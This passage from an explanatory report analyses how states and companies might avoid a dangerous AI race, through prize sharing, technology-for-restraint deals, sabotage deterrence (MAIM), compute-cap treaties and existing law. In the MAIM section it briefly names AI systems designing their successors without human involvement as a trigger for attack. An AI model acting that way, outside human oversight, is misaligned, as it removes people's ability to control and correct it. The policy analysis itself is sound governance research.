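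In the prisoner's dilemma, sharing the gains makes restraint robust because it raises S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races, as well as lowering T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. S rises from 0 to 2.5, so being wrong about its rival does a developer less harm.

But the clause depends on the winner paying, and a state with the total dominance that Tan expects could keep everything. The promise is more credible between companies, because a court can force them to pay. It is also more credible if the gains are large but not decisive, though there is then less reason to race.

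### Fewer developers, fewer chips or a public project

Mergers reduce the number of rivals rather than changing the payoffs. If each developer fails 5 per cent of the time, going from six developers to three cuts the chance of at least one failure from 26 to 14 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms in a less fragmented industry put more of their resources into safety.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, complicate this conclusion. Competitors may deploy earlier than would maximise their joint profit in order to gain a first-mover advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments without bearing the risk. A merger would remove both the pressure to hurry and this reason to wait.

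A cap on computing power would delay AI, but it could also make AI more dangerous when it arrives, because firms with few competitors would have spent some of the lost resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

The same researchers see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, because it would encourage private developers to be more careful. Losing to a careful public project is also less dangerous than losing to a reckless rival, which raises S for a developer that holds back. None of this would persuade a developer that never stops, but a limit on chips could slow it, because training a large model requires chips.

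### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, model a deal between two states in which the leader offers knowledge. Each state can do research at a cost. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may lead to transformative AI, which brings its owner a lasting benefit and the other state a lasting loss.

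Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does research of its own, the deal ends and both are free to race. The laggard gets tested technology for free, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

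Whether the leader and the laggard can agree depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three or more behind, the leader feels too safe to share. This "Goldilocks effect", as they call it, arises when ordinary AI progress is profitable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing without a deal. When ordinary progress is less profitable, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal.

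Higher stakes can make a deal possible. In the example, losing the race does a state 4 units of harm in every later period. If the harm were only 1 unit, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap, but the leader would rather race than share, however small its lead.

Cash payments work less well than shared technology when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off. A laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

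Stafford and Trager find cases in which the deal survives even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example because accidents are very harmful or transformative AI is a long way off. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule, though a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share and end the deal.

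Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The evidence on this exchange is mixed. Several studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974 showed that civilian help could contribute to weapons, most suppliers helped only states that had joined nonproliferation agreements.

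For AI, the deal has two large gaps. First, it restrains the laggard but not the leader, so it makes the outcome safe only if the leader uses the reduced pressure to slow down. Second, a laggard that won't stop under any terms would take the shared technology and continue its research in secret, from a better position than it would have reached alone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should rely on the threat of sabotage. They expect that any great power would disrupt a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, first with covert interference or cyberattacks and in the extreme case by destroying data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to build one. The three call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI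 Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM the attack would come before the rival has superintelligence.

Such attacks have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied sabotage of the German atomic programme in the Second World War and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

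The last row of the table at the start of this section represents sabotage. It assumes that a racer whose project is destroyed gets 0. The rival that held back and attacked it gets 2, which is 1 less than under joint restraint because the attack is costly and dangerous. With a 45 per cent chance of success, T falls to 2.75 and S rises to 0.9. Sabotage that succeeds less than 40 per cent of the time does not deter racing.

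RAND researchers have objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it destroyed, so it may as well try. The example supports this objection. If a sabotaged racer falls back to the 3 it would have had under joint restraint, T is 4.1 when sabotage succeeds 45 per cent of the time and stays above 3 at any success rate short of 100 per cent. Sabotage therefore deters only if it leaves the racer worse off than it would have been under joint restraint.

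Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race at all costs. The rival must spend resources protecting its data centres, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate shows its intentions to other states, which could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". This policy contains a developer that never stops more than it deters one, but containment can still make safe outcomes more likely. If two developers each race 10 per cent of the time, sabotage that stops each racer 45 per cent of the time raises the share of safe outcomes from 81 to 89 per cent.

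Detection is the weakest point of deterrence by sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model it had built relatively cheaply. A state could miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a superintelligence programme and attack it. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its secrets, and may itself provoke the rival.

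False alarms reduce the reward for restraint. If a developer that keeps its word has a 10 per cent chance of losing its project to a mistaken attack, R falls from 3 to 2.7, which is below T at 2.75, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to reduce such errors by opening their data centres to inspection and discussing what would provoke an attack. They suggest that one clear trigger for an attack would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement.

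David Abecassis, one of their critics, doubts that this trigger leaves enough time, because the process might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger if the forecasts are wrong. An earlier trigger would give more warning but also cover more ordinary research, making false alarms more likely.

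Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about escalation. Developers will probably protect their systems better over time, perhaps with AI that finds and fixes weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, only missiles are left, and a state might fire them at a data centre that turned out to be doing something else. The threat also deters only governments that know about it and believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. That is plausible if the race would happen anyway, but a state with no plans for superintelligence would face a new danger of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think anyone can yet say which risk is greater.

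Both sides regard sabotage as temporary. Better algorithms and training spread over many sites will eventually make the large data centres less necessary, and targets will then be harder to find.

### Treaties that cap computing power

A treaty can make the rules explicit before anyone attacks. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for the United States and China to lead. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what analysts think GPT-4's training took. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor, and governments would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

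The draft treaty provides much the same response to a state that breaks the rules as to one that never joins. If there is credible evidence that either is trying to build superintelligence, members would normally start with trade restrictions, sanctions, frozen assets or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. This final threat is the same as MAIM's, but the treaty adds shared inspections to reduce mistakes and an agreed list of milder steps.

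Sanctions alone would have to be heavy and quick. In the example, a treaty penalty of 3 for a lone racer brings T below R only if the racer is caught more than two thirds of the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small breaches, and they note that there are few concrete proposals for such enforcement. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on detecting breaches and assume that states can find ways to punish them.

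A chip cap has an advantage over a fine because it limits what a developer that never stops can do, as well as what it wants to do. A country would be much harder to restrain this way if it made its own advanced chips or had stockpiled them before refusing to join.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

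### How far behind a defector must be

All these responses take time, so they work only if a defector starts far enough behind that the others can discover the breach, decide what to do and stop the defector before it catches up. The safety margin is the catch-up time minus the time needed for detection and response.

The catch-up time in *Agreements Have a Clock* shrinks as a pause goes on. Suppose inspectors need four months to discover a secret project, and each attempt to stop it takes three months and has an independent 45 per cent chance of success.

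| Time since the pause began | Catch-up time | Attempts possible | Chance of stopping the project | Tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 2 | 70% | Any |
| 1 year | 8.61 months | 1 | 45% | 71% |
| 2 years | 5.74 months | 0 | 0% | None |

The agreement stays the same, but the safety margin shrinks from five months to less than two and then disappears, which removes the reason to keep the agreement. AI that speeds up research could cause the same change much sooner. If automation doubled the defector's speed, the first 12 months would become six, too few for even one attempt.

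States can widen the margin by setting the cap well below the level they consider dangerous, inspecting more often or agreeing in advance on how to respond. The margin should also allow for error in estimates of where the danger begins. If it could begin three months of progress earlier than experts think, the other states may have three months less to react.

A verified lead can also make the leader more patient. In Tan's analysis, a leader that knows its rival cannot deploy AGI for a long time does not have to fear being overtaken, and can wait until deployment is worth the risk. But near the end of a race, a laggard with good information may see that its rival is about to win and deploy an unsafe system at once. Tan recommends combining verification with prize sharing to remove that temptation.

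### What the law can already do

No U.S. federal law limits how fast a company may develop AI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model. Federal export controls are stronger. The Commerce Department can restrict sales of advanced chips and models abroad, which slows foreign developers that depend on American chips but does not prevent an American company from training a model at home.

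The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to withdraw a model from the European market. This lowers T for a company that needs European customers. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could race internally without breaking it.

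China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require security assessments for public-facing services that can influence opinion. They do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. The government can stop a Chinese company by other means, though these rules do not require it to, and it can also order the company to assist the state. None of these laws could stop a project that the government itself wanted to continue, unless the project depended on imported chips.
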